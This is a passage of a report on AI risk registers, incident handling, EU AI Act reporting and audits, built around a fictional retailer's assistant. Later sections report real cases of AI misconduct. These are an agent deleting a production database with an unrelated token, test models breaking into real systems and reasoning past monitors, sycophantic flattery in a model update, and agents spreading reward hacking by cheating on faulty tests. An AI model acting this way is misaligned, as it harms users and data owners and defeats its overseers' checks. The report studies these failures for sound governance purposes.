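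Setting the model's randomness to its lowest value may not make its answers repeatable. A supplier's servers often process requests in groups, and small differences in the calculation from one group to the next can change a word and then the rest of the answer. The wording of the customer's earlier messages also affects the answer, so staff need to replay the whole conversation, not only the last question.

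In June there are two suspects, the edit and the model update, and the retailer can separate them by testing all four combinations. Staff take 40 stored questions about faulty goods and ask each one five times, which gives 200 answers per combination. The number of wrong answers is:

| | Old instructions | New instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 1 | 3 |
| New model | 2 | 36 |

Neither change does much harm alone, but together they produce a wrong answer 18% of the time, apparently because the new model follows the request for brevity more literally than the old one. Each company could defend itself with accurate figures. Someone who tested only the new model would see errors rise from 2 to 36 when the instructions changed, and blame the software firm. Someone who tested only the new instructions would see errors rise from 3 to 36 when the model changed, and blame the supplier.

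The retailer can make the full comparison only while the supplier still offers the old model, which is one reason to ask for continued access in the contract. Without the old model, the retailer can fill in only the bottom row. That is enough to choose a correction, since restoring the old instructions would reduce the errors to about 1%. But the retailer would not learn that a model update can make a previously harmless instruction risky, and the next update might cause similar errors.

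Because the supplier controls the model, the retailer cannot see what the supplier changed. Even Anthropic's engineers, who had access to their model and its servers, took weeks to find three faults in 2025. The retailer also cannot rely on asking the assistant why it gave an answer, because the model will produce a plausible explanation whether or not it is true.

Smaller effects are much harder to trace. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference between error rates of 2% and 1%, the retailer would need about 2,300 answers from each version. Software can check that many answers for something simple, such as whether they mention the exception for faulty goods. It helps less with sycophancy, because someone has to judge whether the assistant gave in too easily.

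A technical explanation also leaves out why nobody caught the problem on 1 June. The retailer requires its own staff to run the fifty refund questions before and after every edit, but it did not require this of the software firm. Only one of the fifty questions concerned faulty goods, so the test might have missed the problem anyway. Both gaps are also causes, and the retailer can fix them without the supplier's help.

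TechRadar's *Over half of UK businesses have no idea* reports that only 42% of respondents to an ISACA poll said they could explain an AI failure to their leadership or to regulators, and 20% did not know who would be responsible for one. An honest but partial explanation, such as "The new instructions and the new model together cause the error, and we do not know what changed in the model", is more useful to a regulator than a confident guess.

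### Correcting the cause and checking the result

The retailer rewrites the instructions so that the assistant keeps its answers short but always mentions the exception for faulty goods. It extends the testing rule to the software firm and adds ten questions on faulty goods to the morning test. It also adds a rule to the refund check that blocks any answer about a defect if it mentions 30 days without the exception.

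Clause 10.2 also requires the retailer to determine whether similar nonconformities exist or could occur. The request for brevity may have removed other exceptions, such as those for gift purchases or large appliances. Staff should test these before closing the case.

In a replay of the same 200 questions, the assistant gives one wrong answer. It then resumes answering customers' questions about faulty goods. Over the following week, staff spend 15 hours reading 300 of these conversations and find no errors. By the rule of three, the error rate is now probably below 1%, down from 18%. This shows that the correction worked, but not that the assistant meets its overall limit for refund errors.

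The new testing rule is harder to check because it applies only when someone edits the instructions again. The retailer can keep that part of the case open until the next edit, or ask the software firm to make a trial edit that should fail the test. If the retailer closes the whole case in June, it will have no evidence that anybody follows the rule.

The model update, the edit and the correction could each count as a significant change, which triggers a new risk assessment under ISO/IEC clause 8.2, although the clause does not list an incident as a trigger. The June case also provides new evidence. The retailer had assumed that 5% of customers who get a wrong refund statement lose money, but 15% of these 140 customers did. If that share applied to all 160 errors in a normal month, customers would lose €2,880 a month instead of €960. The 15% share probably applies only to refusals, which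 is another reason to count them separately from false promises.

Under clause 9.3, top management reviews the AI management system at planned intervals, including trends in nonconformities and corrective actions. A rising number of cases can be a good sign if staff have started looking harder for errors, so managers should see how many conversations staff read as well as how many errors they found.

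### When the law requires a report

Most failures of this kind never reach a regulator. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents, and its definition in Article 3 depends on the consequence. An incident or malfunction of an AI system is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to:

- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
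- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

Article 72 requires providers of high-risk systems to run post-market monitoring, which means collecting and analysing data on how a system performs throughout its lifetime. Providers need a written plan, and the monitoring should be proportionate to the risks. Deployers supply some of the data.

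CEN's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the European quality management standard EN 18286, is meant to help providers meet such duties. Its October 2025 draft has separate clauses on post-market monitoring, serious incidents and nonconformities. An annex matches the draft's clauses with those of ISO/IEC 42001, so a retailer that already has an AI management system would not have to start again. The draft defines a complaint as a claim that an AI system breaks regulatory requirements or has caused or is causing harm. The definition doesn't require any particular form, so support staff need to recognise complaints in ordinary messages.

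Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system reports a serious incident to the market surveillance authority of the country where it happened. It must do so as soon as it establishes a causal link with the system, or a reasonable likelihood of one. The Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider or deployer becomes aware of the incident. Developers of general-purpose models have similar deadlines if they sign the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary code from July 2025:

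| Incident | High-risk system (Article 73) | General-purpose model (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, affecting people in several EU countries | 2 days | No separate deadline |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate deadline | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

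A provider can send an incomplete report first and add to it later. This suits language models because finding the cause can easily take longer than 15 days. The provider must also investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action, but until it has informed the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Copying the instructions and the model version before changing anything therefore helps the provider comply.

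A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. If it can't reach the provider, it takes on the provider's reporting duties. It must also keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless another law provides otherwise.

These duties depend on the high-risk classification, so they should apply in practice only from its postponed dates in December 2027 and August 2028. Mills still gives August 2026 as the start of the high-risk obligations, while Ad Hoc News reports the December 2027 date from the political agreement reached in May.

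### Failures below the threshold

Article 73 applies to a language model failure only if the system is high-risk and the consequence is serious. The retailer's assistant is not high-risk, so the retailer does not have to report under this article even if a customer is badly burned. According to Ad Hoc News, European Commission guidance classes tools for assessing job candidates as high-risk but excludes pure scheduling software. If the retailer used the same language model to rank applicants, it would also have to consider whether the consequence of a failure was serious.

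Most of the failure modes in earlier sections would not pass that test either:

| Failure | Serious under the Act's definition? | Other duties that may apply |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant invents a 60-day return period | No | Consumer law |
| It confirms a promise that no manager made | No | Consumer and contract law |
| It gives out a fraudster's phone number | Unclear, as the definition does not mention financial loss | Data protection law, if personal data leaks |
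| It sends a customer's address to a stranger | Possibly, as a breach of data protection duties | Data protection law |
| The servers time out for an hour | No, unless critical infrastructure depends on them | Service terms in contracts |
| It calls a recalled heater safe and a customer suffers severe burns | Yes | Product safety law and liability |

The threshold applies to the consequence of each incident and takes little account of how many small incidents there are. The 140 false refusals cost customers €2,520 in all, and 14,000 would cost about a hundred times as much without harming anyone's health. The threshold is reasonable because authorities could not read a report on every wrong answer, but the reports they do receive will show very little about how often language models mislead people.

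Data protection law is likely to matter first for the leaked address. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), an organisation normally has 72 hours after learning of a personal data breach to notify the data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected without undue delay. These duties apply even if the AI system is not classified as high-risk. Companies that process data for the retailer, such as the software firm, must tell the retailer about a breach without undue delay.

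The incident record should therefore show when someone first became aware of the failure and why the retailer did or did not notify an authority. Without the reason, a missing report may look like an oversight.

### The model supplier's duties

The Act treats the company that provides a general-purpose model separately from the company that builds a system on it. Under Article 53, the model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations. The retailer or the software firm can use this information when looking for the cause of a failure.

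Under Article 55, only providers of models with systemic risk must keep track of serious incidents and report them, along with possible corrective measures, without undue delay to the European Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, to national authorities. The Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. It is less clear how far the reporting duty covers a model still in testing, as the break-ins of 2026 showed.

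Article 55 does not require the provider to send these reports to its customers. A retailer could be running a model with a serious fault that the provider has reported to the AI Office but not to the retailer. Only a contract term requiring the provider to share incident reports closes this gap.

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Providers have until 2 August 2027 to make models released before August 2025 comply. Postponing the high-risk rules did not change these dates. The retailer's supplier may therefore already have to report a serious incident that the provider of a high-risk system built on the same model would not have to report until December 2027.

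### What an auditor looks for

CEN defines an audit as a systematic and independent process for obtaining evidence and evaluating it objectively against set criteria. A company can audit itself, a customer can audit its supplier, or an outside body can audit a company for certification. Clause 9.2 of ISO/IEC 42001 requires internal audits at planned intervals. The organisation sets the objectives, criteria and scope of each audit, chooses auditors who can be impartial and reports the results to the relevant managers.

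Following one failure through the records is a good way to test a whole process. For the June case, an auditor could ask for the following:

| Evidence | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|
| The stored conversation, instructions, model version and help-page extracts | They match the complaint, and nobody has edited them since |
| The incident record | It shows when staff became aware, who took charge and what they decided |
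| The containment log | Questions about faulty goods really did go to staff from the time stated |
| The list of affected customers | A fresh search of the logs finds the same 140 people |
| Letters to customers and the decision on legal notices | They follow the communication plan and give reasons |
| The replay results | All four combinations are there, with the answers as well as the totals |
| The corrective action | It addresses the causes found, and has an owner and a date |
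| The test after the correction | Staff chose the sample and the passing score before they saw the results |
| The risk assessment and register | They include the new 15% figure and link to the incident |
| The closure and the management review | Someone other than the person who made the edit closed the case |

The auditor should choose the failure from the raw complaints or logs. If the retailer picks the case, or the auditor picks from the register or a list of closed corrective actions, the audit will miss failures that nobody recorded properly. If the retailer fails to record one complaint in ten, an auditor who traces 20 randomly chosen complaints has an 88% chance of finding at least one that is missing from the register.

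Auditors also compare the documents with what people do. They might ask the developer at the software firm to demonstrate an edit to the instructions, and check whether the fifty questions run. If the supplier has withdrawn the old language model, nobody can repeat the replay, and auditors have only the saved answers to examine.

### Certification and its rules

Bodies that certify management systems follow a general standard, ISO/IEC 17021-1. ISO/IEC 42006, published in July 2025, adds requirements for bodies that certify AI management systems, including the knowledge their auditors need. An auditor who knows information security well may not know, for example, why 20 replays are better than one. National accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in the United Kingdom, assess the certification bodies.

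In the first stage of the initial audit, auditors review the organisation's documents and decide whether it is ready for the second, in which they examine how it carries out its processes. A certificate normally lasts three years, with at least one surveillance audit each calendar year except when a recertification audit is due. If auditors find a major nonconformity, one that affects the system's ability to achieve its intended results, the certification body must verify the correction before issuing the certificate. For a minor one, the body only has to accept the organisation's plan to correct it.

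The organisation pays for its own audit, so the certifier has a reason to keep it happy. To limit this conflict, ISO/IEC 17021-1 requires certification bodies to manage threats to their impartiality and bars them from offering consultancy on management systems, but the organisation being audited still pays them.

Auditors also see only a sample of a company's records, perhaps a few days' worth in a year. They check whether the management system meets the requirements of ISO/IEC 42001 and whether the organisation follows it. The June case could count in the retailer's favour, because the retailer found the cause, compensated customers and changed its rules. An auditor would have more reason to worry about a retailer with no recorded failures. A small shop with a carefully restricted assistant might mislead hardly anyone and still fail the audit because it lacks an internal audit programme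 or a management review.

Anyone who relies on a certificate should read its scope, because a certificate for a supplier's AI development in one office may not cover the service that the retailer buys. Customers can also ask for the kind of evidence in the checklist, with names removed, to learn more about how the company deals with failures.

### What organisations do in practice

In *Lessons from businesses on using ISO/IEC 42001*, published by the British AI Standards Hub, Adams reports that few of the organisations with early experience of the standard had set up monitoring beyond their existing protocols, and that some monitored their AI systems only ad hoc. Many were still planning their controls. Those already following standards for information security or quality management suggested that they could update their existing controls at little cost, although those controls were not designed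 for AI.

That may work for access rights or supplier contracts, but an ordinary quality process is unlikely to include replaying a question 200 times. Organisations also told Adams that suppliers should show that their AI systems are safe. This is reasonable for the model itself, though no supplier could have tested the retailer's rule on faulty goods. Adams works for the British Standards Institution (BSI) and does not say how many organisations the account covers, so it is best read as describing common difficulties among early adopters.

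BSI's November report, *Human by Design* (2026), repeats two findings from BSI's study *The cost of AI failure*: 75% of organisations had experienced an AI failure in the past year, and 38% had an AI governance programme. BSI polled 1,287 business leaders in nine markets and seven sectors for the November report, but the report does not say whether the two findings come from that poll. It also gives the 75% figure without defining "failure", which could mean anything from a bad summary to a data breach.

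Mills dates the failure study to October and adds that 47% of businesses had a formal process for managing AI incidents. If the 75% and the 47% describe the same group of businesses, at least 28% had a failure in the past year and have no such process. A year earlier, Infosecurity Magazine's *BSI Warns of Looming AI Governance Crisis* reported that 29% had processes for managing AI incidents promptly and that a third had a process for logging concerns or inaccuracies. The increase from 29% to 47% is encouraging, but it is weak evidence of a trend because the questions may have differed.

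BSI has a commercial interest in these results because it sells certification, and alarm about missing governance is good for that business. The catalogue page for CEN's quality management standard, for example, lists BSI among the accredited certification bodies. This interest doesn't make the figures wrong, and other surveys suggest the same thing.

IBM, which sells AI governance products, surveyed 3,221 executives at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in Europe, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. *Eight in Ten EMEA Enterprises Escalate AI Incidents to Board or C-Suite* (IBM, 2026) reports that 80% had seen an AI incident reach their board or senior leadership in the past year. Only 40% of the organisations where this happened reported changing their AI governance policy or framework in response, according to *AI incidents reach senior leaders while governance changes lag,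 IBM survey finds* (Nordqvist, 2026).

The organisations outside the 40% may still have addressed the problem. The retailer's June correction, for example, changed a set of instructions, a test and a contract rule, but might not have touched the governance policy. A survey of corrective action would need data on whether the same failure happened again.

None of these surveys compares certified organisations with uncertified ones, so they provide no evidence that certification reduces failures. Public records would not easily supply that evidence either. Oxford Economics' *Mapping the unknown* points out that incident databases depend on crowdsourcing and inconsistent standards, and that companies' public filings describe AI risks in generic terms.

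A useful study would have independent readers apply one definition of failure to conversations from certified and uncertified companies. Companies' own counts would be unreliable, because a certified company that looks harder for failures will find more. The readers would need roughly 11,700 conversations from each group to detect a fall in the error rate from 0.4% to 0.2%, and more if companies differ widely. They should also compare the same companies before and after certification, because careful companies may be more likely to seek it.

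## Where the mappings fall short

The retailer's failures fit its register fairly well, but they are fictional, and its staff could trace most of them to a help page or an instruction. Three real failures from 2025 and 2026 are a harder test of the mappings.

### OpenAI's sycophantic update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its ChatGPT service. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day.

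The update combined several changes, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main training signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Before launch, the automated evaluations generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update.

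A company whose staff used ChatGPT would probably record this incident in its supplier category, as a model update that lasted less than a week. OpenAI itself could file it under "human-AI configuration", NIST's heading for overreliance. Either way, the entry would describe a single event with a likely cause and a completed correction.

Neither would show how many people the update harmed, because nobody knows. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the update. If one in 100,000 of them had made a bad decision because of the update, that would be 5,000 people, and few would have complained about an answer they liked.

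The entries would also omit a weakness in how OpenAI approved the update. OpenAI used positive user feedback both to train the model and to help decide whether to launch it, so that feedback was likely to look good even if the training had made the model too agreeable. OpenAI has since committed to blocking launches over problems such as hallucination and deception even when user tests look good.

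### A deleted production database

Mills described a coding agent that deleted a company's database in nine seconds. The agent was working for PocketOS, which makes booking management software for car rental firms. The company's founder, Jer Crane, gives a detailed account in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

On Friday 24 April 2026, the agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in PocketOS's staging environment, where developers try out changes. It ran into a login problem and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume, which held the company's live data. It made the deletion with an access token from an unrelated file. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses, but the token also allowed deletions.

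When people arrived to collect rental cars the next morning, the firms had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and reconstructed what it could from payment records, calendars and emails. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the outage lasted 30 hours. Railway, which hosted the database, later recovered all the data, according to Mahmoud Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. Railway already delayed deletions made through its website by 48 hours, but it carried out those made through its API immediately. It has since added a delay to the API as well.

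PocketOS would probably file this incident as a harmful tool action, under service disruption, with "excessive agency" as the OWASP name. According to *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated summary in the incident monitor of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), the agent misinterpreted a routine task and caused significant data loss. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* page lists the incident as one that implicated Railway's software interface.

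The rental firms lost data that weekend, but Railway later recovered the database, so the OECD summary is now partly out of date. A register can also become outdated unless each consequence is dated and someone checks it again later.

Attributing the deletion to a misinterpretation also omits the token, the lack of any delay and where the backups were stored. The two companies disagree about the token. Crane says that Railway offered no way to limit what a token could do. Abdelwahab says that narrower tokens existed, but that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. An employee filling in a single "cause" field would have to take a side. Crane also published the agent's explanation that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment, but a model's account of itself is weak evidence.

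### Break-ins during security tests

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its models entered real organisations' systems during exercises that measure how well a model can find and exploit security weaknesses. The models were told they had no internet access, but an outside partner's test environments were connected by mistake. The models also ran without the safeguards included in released versions. One model put harmful code in a public software library, and 15 outside systems installed it.

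Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the first disclosure, covered three of the incidents. It also mentioned OpenAI's 21 July report that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. At that point Anthropic considered its incidents closer to operational failures than to model misbehaviour, because the models' written reasoning repeatedly described the targets as simulated.

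In September, Anthropic revised this view after researchers reran parts of the worst incident with edited evidence. Clearer evidence that the systems were real did little to change the model's behaviour, and the model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model that received the same outputs without the earlier context were much more likely to identify the outputs as coming from real systems. Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned with a bias towards continuing and were reckless, meaning willing to cause harm in the narrow pursuit of a task.

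A register entry from July would have recorded a misconfigured test environment, under security and supplier, with better isolation as the correction. That would be accurate, since Anthropic believes the incidents would not have happened in properly isolated environments. But the entry would omit the model's tendency to take harmful actions, which carries over to other settings. In a simulated version of the worst incident, the model involved took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. Two newer models behaved similarly about 30% of the time, though only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

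Isolation would not have helped in a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute either. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) explains that the institute had deliberately given the same model internet access for a test, and that the model took unauthorised actions there too.

The organisations whose systems the models entered would have reported a break-in by an outsider. An inventory of their own AI systems would not have helped them anticipate the break-in, because the models belonged to someone else.

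### Causes and owners

These cases support the objection that one label can cover causes that need different fixes. "Harmful tool actions" applies to both the database deletion and the break-ins. A token with fewer permissions would have prevented the deletion, but it would not stop a model from ignoring signs that it is attacking a real company.

The best reply is that the retailer's register has separate fields for the risk source and the controls, so two entries with the same failure mode can lead to different corrections. This works when staff can find the cause. Anthropic needed more than a month to revise its explanation, even with access to the models' internal workings, and it still found no single root cause in their training. A deployer will often have only the first plausible explanation. It should record how confident it is in that explanation and when it will review it, or the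 case may close with the wrong correction.

Responsibility is harder to assign because at least four companies contributed to the PocketOS deletion. PocketOS stored the token, Railway carried out the deletion immediately, Cursor's maker supplied the agent, and Anthropic supplied the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that Crane placed more weight on the surrounding systems than on the model's decision. A change by almost any of the four companies might have prevented the deletion, so the rule that a risk belongs to whoever can change its main source gives several answers.

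A risk owner only has to reduce the risk to their own organisation. PocketOS can search its files for stray tokens and start keeping a backup with another company without first winning its argument with Railway. This is a good reason for each company to have its own risk owner, instead of one owner for the whole incident. It helps the rental firms less, since they had no direct contract with Railway for this service and may never have heard of it. They could still save the next day's bookings every evening, but they would have to know that they needed to.

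### Harm to users and unexpected uses

Another objection is that harm to users can cost a company very little. Suppose a customer tells the retailer's assistant that a kettle with a damaged cord is surely fine to use, the assistant agrees, and the customer gives the chat five stars. Measured against the retailer's objectives, the chat looks like a success until someone gets an electric shock.

The standards address this through the impact assessment and prEN 18228's focus on harm to people. An organisation that rates every failure twice would not count the five stars as a benefit to the customer. But it can rate only the harm it finds, and the evidence it already collects (ratings, complaints and repeat visits) may favour an agreeable assistant. The second rating therefore needs its own evidence. Each month, the retailer could test the assistant with 100 false claims, such as "your manager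 promised me a refund", and count how many it accepts.

Much of the risk process begins with a system's intended use, but a general-purpose model has no settled intended use. OpenAI says that people had begun to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of a year earlier and had not made a primary focus. A risk register organised by expected use would have had no obvious place for the risks of that use.

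A deployer can reply that it does decide what the model is used for, even if the model's developer cannot. The retailer chose deliveries, returns and products, and can have the assistant decline everything else. This argument is mostly convincing, but real conversations do not always stay within those limits. For example, someone might ask about returning a late husband's unopened birthday present, and the way the assistant answers could hurt them even if every fact is right. An assessment based on the three subjects would treat this as an ordinary refund question.

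The reply is much weaker for the developer, because people buy a general-purpose model partly for uses that nobody has listed. The developer has to watch how people use the model and repeat the assessment when a new use becomes common.

### When many companies share a model

Each deployer keeps its own risk register, but many deployers use the same few models. Suppose 1,000 shops each face a 1% chance every month that a model update will badly damage their refund answers. If their models were unrelated, about ten shops would have the problem in a typical month. If they all shared one model, no shop would have the problem in 99 months out of 100, and all 1,000 would have it in the remaining month.

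The average is the same, and every shop would record the same 1% in its risk register. But the bad month would be much worse than 100 months with ten cases each, because the supplier's support staff would hear from every shop at once and an insurer that covered many of them would face all the claims together.

Adding a second model is of limited help because models often make the same mistakes. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of more than 350 models in which two models gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time when both were wrong. If that rate applied to refunds, a retailer that compared two models' answers and investigated only disagreements would miss about 60% of the cases where both were wrong.

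However, a shared fault is easier to notice and repair. OpenAI recognised the problem with its update within days, and one rollback restored the earlier model for everyone. If a thousand shops each had a different fault, each would have to find its own. This advantage is smaller for failures that users rarely report, such as a false refusal that they believe. The supplier or a regulator would have to combine records from many shops to spot those, because no single register can show that failures coincide.

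### Harm before launch

The break-ins also show that a model can do damage before deployment. One of the four was an internal research model, and another was an early version of a model released later. A company that starts its risk register at launch would have no entry for either.

This objection is the easiest to answer because ISO/IEC 23894 maps the risk process to the whole life cycle of an AI system, so an organisation can treat a test as an activity with its own scope, limits and controls. Anthropic has since hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside partners that run unreleased models without safeguards. The retailer needs the same precautions on a smaller scale. When it tests the assistant by hiding an instruction in a document or making the order lookup return the wrong record, it should use only test accounts and give the assistant no working connection to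 email or payments.

Anticipating what a test might provoke is harder. Anthropic had never run a test in which a security exercise gave mixed signals about whether it was real and had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test and expects that other gaps remain.

### Open problems in frontier AI risk management

Some of these difficulties come from poor practice, while others would defeat a careful organisation. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, offer a way to tell them apart. They reviewed the literature on each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, for frontier AI, by which they mean general-purpose systems. They then sorted the unsolved problems into three kinds:

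- a lack of scientific or technical consensus
- a poor fit with established risk management, or a challenge to it
- shortcomings in putting into practice what people already agree on

The mix of problem types differs by stage. Of the ten problems listed under planning, five concern fit and five concern practice. Of the eleven under analysis, five reflect a lack of consensus. An organisation can therefore do much to improve its scope and limits by working harder, but more effort will not give it an agreed method for estimating some risks.

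Ziosi and colleagues find that, in identifying risks, many developers' safety frameworks concentrate on what a model can do and how it tends to behave. They are less systematic in covering the tools and access it is given and where it runs. The PocketOS token is an example of what this approach can miss. Traditional techniques also have limits. In failure mode and effects analysis, engineers divide a system into elements and consider how each could fail, but such methods were designed for bounded systems that behave predictably. Incident databases are a poor substitute because they cannot contain failures that have never happened.

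The mappings are also weak on controls, many of which are too new to have a track record. In its review, Anthropic tested monitors that read a model's reasoning for signs of reckless behaviour. They would have missed the worst of the break-ins because, based on that reasoning, they classified the environment as simulated. Listing "monitoring of model reasoning" as a control in a risk register would not have revealed this weakness.

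In their findings on analysis, Ziosi and colleagues point out that a capability test measures what a model can do, which is not the same as the risk it poses. Results can change with small differences in wording, and tests may give a model fewer attempts or weaker tools than it will have in use. Most tests also examine one model in isolation. After a model's release, there is limited data on where companies use it and how it affects people, and companies share little of that data. Outside assessors could provide a check, but the developer often chooses and pays them. There is also little agreement on how to combine this evidence into a single estimate or present that estimate without false precision.

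The paper starts from harm to people, following the safety guide ISO/IEC Guide 51, so it does not count insuring against a risk or accepting it as mitigation. It proposes no solutions and leaves out monitoring and reporting. Ziosi and colleagues warn that a subject may have a short list of problems only because researchers have not studied it closely. Much of their evidence concerns the largest developers, so a retailer with an assistant built for a narrow purpose will find some of the problems easier than the paper suggests.

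### Failures between agents

The retailer's register is designed for a single assistant. If the retailer divided the work among several agents, the result could be unsafe even if each agent did its part properly.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight coders. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The researchers repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually running each arrangement about 30 times. One task was to write a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection.

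The agents had to choose between a safety goal and a cost goal because they could not meet both. The program had to catch at least 95% of sepsis cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 a patient. Treating a patient cost $4,000 and discharging one cost $500. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis, so reaching 95% meant treating at least 27 people, which raised the average cost across all 100 patients to at least $1,445.

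Teams generally made worse choices than single agents. With Claude Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. The size of a model's gap on one task therefore did not predict its gap on the other. On ten consulting tasks, Opus 4.1 also showed a clear gap, while the other models' gaps were smaller or less consistent.

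Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from research on bystanders who each leave it to someone else to help. In teams, agents were less likely to test the finished program, notice that it missed patients and try to fix it. Across the five models, a single agent's program caught 24 percentage points more cases than a team's. When the researchers adjusted for those three behaviours, the difference fell to 4 points. They did not assign the behaviours at random, so this does not prove that the behaviours caused the gap. The link was also weaker for the news task.

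Having agents review each other's work did not reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to consider safety, and neither did a group chat. The most dependable remedy combined a written safety specification from the manager with one coder who was responsible for the whole program's safety and could change any file. This supports the practice of giving each risk a single owner with the power to act. It also shows why eight register entries for eight modules would not be enough, since nobody would own the program as a whole. The study covers only Claude models, and the researchers chose software tasks where earlier work had found a gap, so its figures do not show how common the problem is.

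Bad behaviour can also spread from one agent to another. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to study reward hacking, which means exploiting a flaw in how a task is graded. Vaid gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test. Agents could fail the test or report it, but they could pass it only by cheating, which the instructions forbade.

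Seven percent of the agents working alone cheated. In teams that shared a record of earlier work, 33% cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests is accepted. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting a cheat was not enough to stop other agents from cheating. In one experiment, an AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record also cheated. In a risk register, the reviewer would look like an excellent control, with a rejection rate above 99%, but the entry would omit that rejected work stayed where other agents could copy it. An organisation that runs teams of agents should probably also remove rejected work from the shared record.

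Cheating partly carried over to new work. Within the same conversation, 70% of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. When a new agent took over with only written notes, the cheating rate was 39%. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

Warnings from honest agents worked better than rejection. In one set of teams, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test cut this to 12, and a second cut it to 2. Warnings were much less effective once the cheat had been accepted into the record.

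Most of these figures come from one OpenAI model. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and every task was a programming problem with a single faulty test. In the networks, all 3,055 agents followed the rule on their second problem. The results are strong evidence that cheating can spread, but they do not show how often it does in a working company.

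### Agents from other organisations

An organisation that runs all its own agents can at least change them. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (2026), from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources, summarises a study the department commissioned from Gradient Institute, a research organisation. The study distinguishes three tiers by how much governance the agents share. In the first, one organisation governs every agent; in the second, several organisations accept common rules; and in the third, agents meet on public networks where nobody is in charge.

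Reid and colleagues warn that organisations can misjudge their tier. The retailer would naturally put its assistant in the first tier, since it deals with customers and not with other companies' agents. But a customer might send a shopping agent to argue about a refund. The retailer governs its own agent but knows nothing about the customer's, so its tests can cover only its own agent's side of the exchange.

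The department's page groups the failures into four types: poor coordination, the spread of errors, conflicting incentives, and damage to shared infrastructure. In a public experiment that shows how errors spread, one agent invented a contact list, and a second created an empty file whose name implied that it held 93 contacts. The other agents took the file as evidence that the list had existed and spent their effort trying to recover it, although people repeatedly told them it had never existed. Each agent's step was understandable, so someone using a risk register to look for the faulty agent would find at most the first one.

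For errors like this, Reid and colleagues recommend considering structured handoffs, in which agents pass information in fixed fields instead of free text. If the retailer's assistant sent returns to a warehouse agent, the handoff could require the purchase date and whether the customer had opened the box. An empty field would stop the process instead of letting either agent guess.

The study lets organisations choose among the controls it offers. It also argues that companies can extend much of their existing governance to agents, such as limiting permissions and having different people request and approve an action. Other practices transfer badly because agents can act faster than a supervisor can intervene, one flaw can appear in every copy, and the threat of dismissal has no effect on them. The study's consultations in mid-2026 found that companies rarely connected agents on purpose.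 Most retailers therefore have time to prepare, although they do not control when their customers start using agents.

### What customisation can fix

Defenders of the standards can fairly reply that nobody meant the lists to be complete, and that organisations should add to them. On this view, a register that cannot describe the PocketOS deletion needs another column, and the standard needs no change. The retailer could add the following fields in an afternoon:

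| New field | What it would have recorded |
|---|---|
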